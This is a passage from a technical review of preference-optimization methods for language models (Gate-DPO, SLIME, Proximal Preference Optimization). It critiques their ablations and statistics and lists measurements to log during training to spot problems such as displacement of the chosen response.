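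Mouiche and Bahi tracked this weight, multiplied by β, on held-out pairs over the first 4,500 training examples. On the Pythia run it fell by 43.5% with DPO and by about 25% with either gate. Both gates slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the weight fell by 5.0% with DPO and by 14.3% with the percentile gate. Part of the slowing comes from the measurement itself, because a gated run's weight is computed from the gated lead.

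The size of Gate-DPO's benefit is uncertain. In a separate test of different thresholds on the same model, which the paper says used the same training budget, DPO lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 4.84 units instead of 11.90, less than half as much. Gate-DPO did better than DPO in both tests. Displacement also varied between models. On LLaMA-7B, DPO changed the chosen log-probability by only −0.06 on the Anthropic data and by +1.13 on UltraFeedback.

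There is less evidence about answer quality. Judge models compared gated and ungated versions of several losses on 30 prompts, and the gated version won all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. The comparisons are not independent, because they share prompts and training runs, and with 30 prompts a single win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The judges chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference. In one case, a fluent but off-topic gated answer lost to a DPO answer that repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times.

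### SLIME's anchor and cut-off

*SLIME* adds two terms to its gated hinge. An anchor of strength 0.1 trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and a penalty on the rejected response grows when any of its tokens becomes very unlikely. Both terms still apply after a pair has passed the hard margin.

In an ablation on Gemma3-4B, the developers removed one part at a time.

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
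|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| No anchor | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| No penalty on unlikely rejected tokens | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| No soft gate | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| No hard cut-off | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Removing the anchor from *SLIME* lowered its MT-Bench score by 0.94 points, to about the same as DPO's 5.15 on this model. Removing the cut-off lowered the score by 0.25. Changing only the exponent in the token penalty moved the score between 5.66 and 6.15 with no clear trend, so 0.25 is within the variation one would expect from small changes, while the anchor's effect is larger than that range. Every run used one random seed, so the ablation is fair evidence for the anchor and almost none for the cut-off.

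The version without a soft gate is presumably an ordinary hinge with an anchor and the token penalty, while the version without a cut-off replaces the hinge with a smooth curve. Their MT-Bench scores differ by only 0.1, and earlier comparisons also found small differences between hinge and logistic losses.

The proposed explanation is that margin losses make a model "unlearn" good responses. On Gemma3-4B, SimPO's Arena-Hard score fell to 0.7, from 7.6 after fine-tuning, but its MT-Bench score rose from 4.71 to 5.03. The paper reports only final scores, not log-probabilities from the SimPO run, so the cause could be displacement, a poor choice of settings, or something else.

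### Clipping in Proximal Preference Optimization

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, borrow clipping from PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They save a copy of the model before each batch and take three steps on that batch. Let ρ be the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability in the saved copy. The method multiplies each DPO score by its ratio, giving

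ρ_c s_c − ρ_r s_r,

and computes the same quantity with both ratios clipped to between 0.85 and 1.15. The smaller of the two goes into the logistic loss. A further term penalises KL divergence from the reference model.

As printed, clipping limits the multiplier when a pair's ratio leaves this range, but the pair still contributes a gradient. Clipping removes the gradient in PPO because the ratio there multiplies a fixed number, whereas here it multiplies the score, which still depends on the model. If ρ_c is clipped at 1.15, the term becomes 1.15s_c, and its gradient is 1.15 times the DPO gradient. The paper's own gradient formula gives the same result, which contradicts its claim that such pairs contribute no gradient and that training therefore stops on pairs it has already fitted.

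The GPT-2 ablation separates the effect of clipping from that of the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The KL divergence is a per-token average.

| Version | Accuracy on held-out pairs | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| No KL penalty | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| No clipping | 0.48 | 60.9 |

In the ablation, clipping was essential but the KL penalty was not. However, plain DPO, which uses neither, reached an accuracy of 0.56 and a divergence of 1.1 on the same data, so the instability seems to come from the probability ratios. If a response's log-probability rises by 2 units within a batch, an unclipped ratio multiplies its score by 7.4. Clipping fixes a problem that DPO doesn't have, so the ablation isn't evidence that DPO needs clipping.

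Even with clipping, taking five steps per batch instead of three pushed the divergence above 60 and made accuracy collapse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues used only 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per dataset, and models with at most about a billion parameters. With 100 test pairs, an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the jump in divergence is more convincing than the differences in accuracy.

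### Warning signs in a training log

These experiments suggest four measurements to take at regular checkpoints, on training pairs and on a fixed set of held-out pairs.

| Measurement | Consistent with useful selection | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active pairs | Falls gradually as the model learns | Falls to almost nothing within a few steps |
| Chosen log-probability | Steady or rising | Falls together with that of other good text |
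| Distribution of margins | Fewer misranked pairs over time | Average grows while a group of pairs moves further below zero |
| Length of new answers | Stable, or rises and levels off | Keeps rising while accuracy on pairs stays flat |

If nearly all pairs are still below a hinge loss's target at the end of training, the cut-off excluded very few pairs and can't explain a gain. A sudden fall in the share of active pairs, those still below the target, means that the updates now depend on only a few pairs. This happened in the small-model runs by Yao and colleagues that stalled when they raised β. For a logistic loss, the effective number of pairs, (Σw)²/Σw², can replace the active share. If the loss includes an anchor or a token penalty, logging each term's gradient separately helps, because inactive pairs still affect the model through those terms.

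When the log-probability of the chosen answer falls, scoring alternative answers helps show where the probability went. For safety training, these alternatives should include differently worded refusals and examples of compliance. If the refusals gain probability, the displacement is probably benign. If every prepared answer loses probability, it has gone to text outside the set, and someone has to read new samples from the model to see where.

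An average margin can hide the pairs that have the most weight in the update. An average of 3 could mean that every pair is at 3, or that 90% are at 5 and 10% are at −15. In the second case, the misranked 10% has about 94% of the total logistic weight. If the margins of those pairs keep falling while the rest improve, their labels probably conflict with the other data, and someone should check a sample by hand before giving them more weight.

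The loss can fall normally while a model's answers keep getting longer, as happened when SLiC-HF trained a model on other models' summaries, so measuring output length requires generating answers. Logging the share of answers that reach the length limit also helps catch repetition loops.

The order of events in the logs can rule out some explanations. If quality fell before the chosen log-probability did, displacement did not start the decline. The reverse order doesn't prove that displacement caused it, because label errors, a high learning rate or too many passes over the data could produce both changes. To test the cause, one can resume training from the last good checkpoint with several variants of the loss or data, each for the same number of updates. If adding an anchor improves quality, that alone doesn't show that displacement was the cause, because imitation can improve answers by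 itself, as MixDPO's results suggest. One variant should therefore use only imitation. To test whether particular pairs are responsible, another variant should remove them, and a control should remove the same number of pairs at random.
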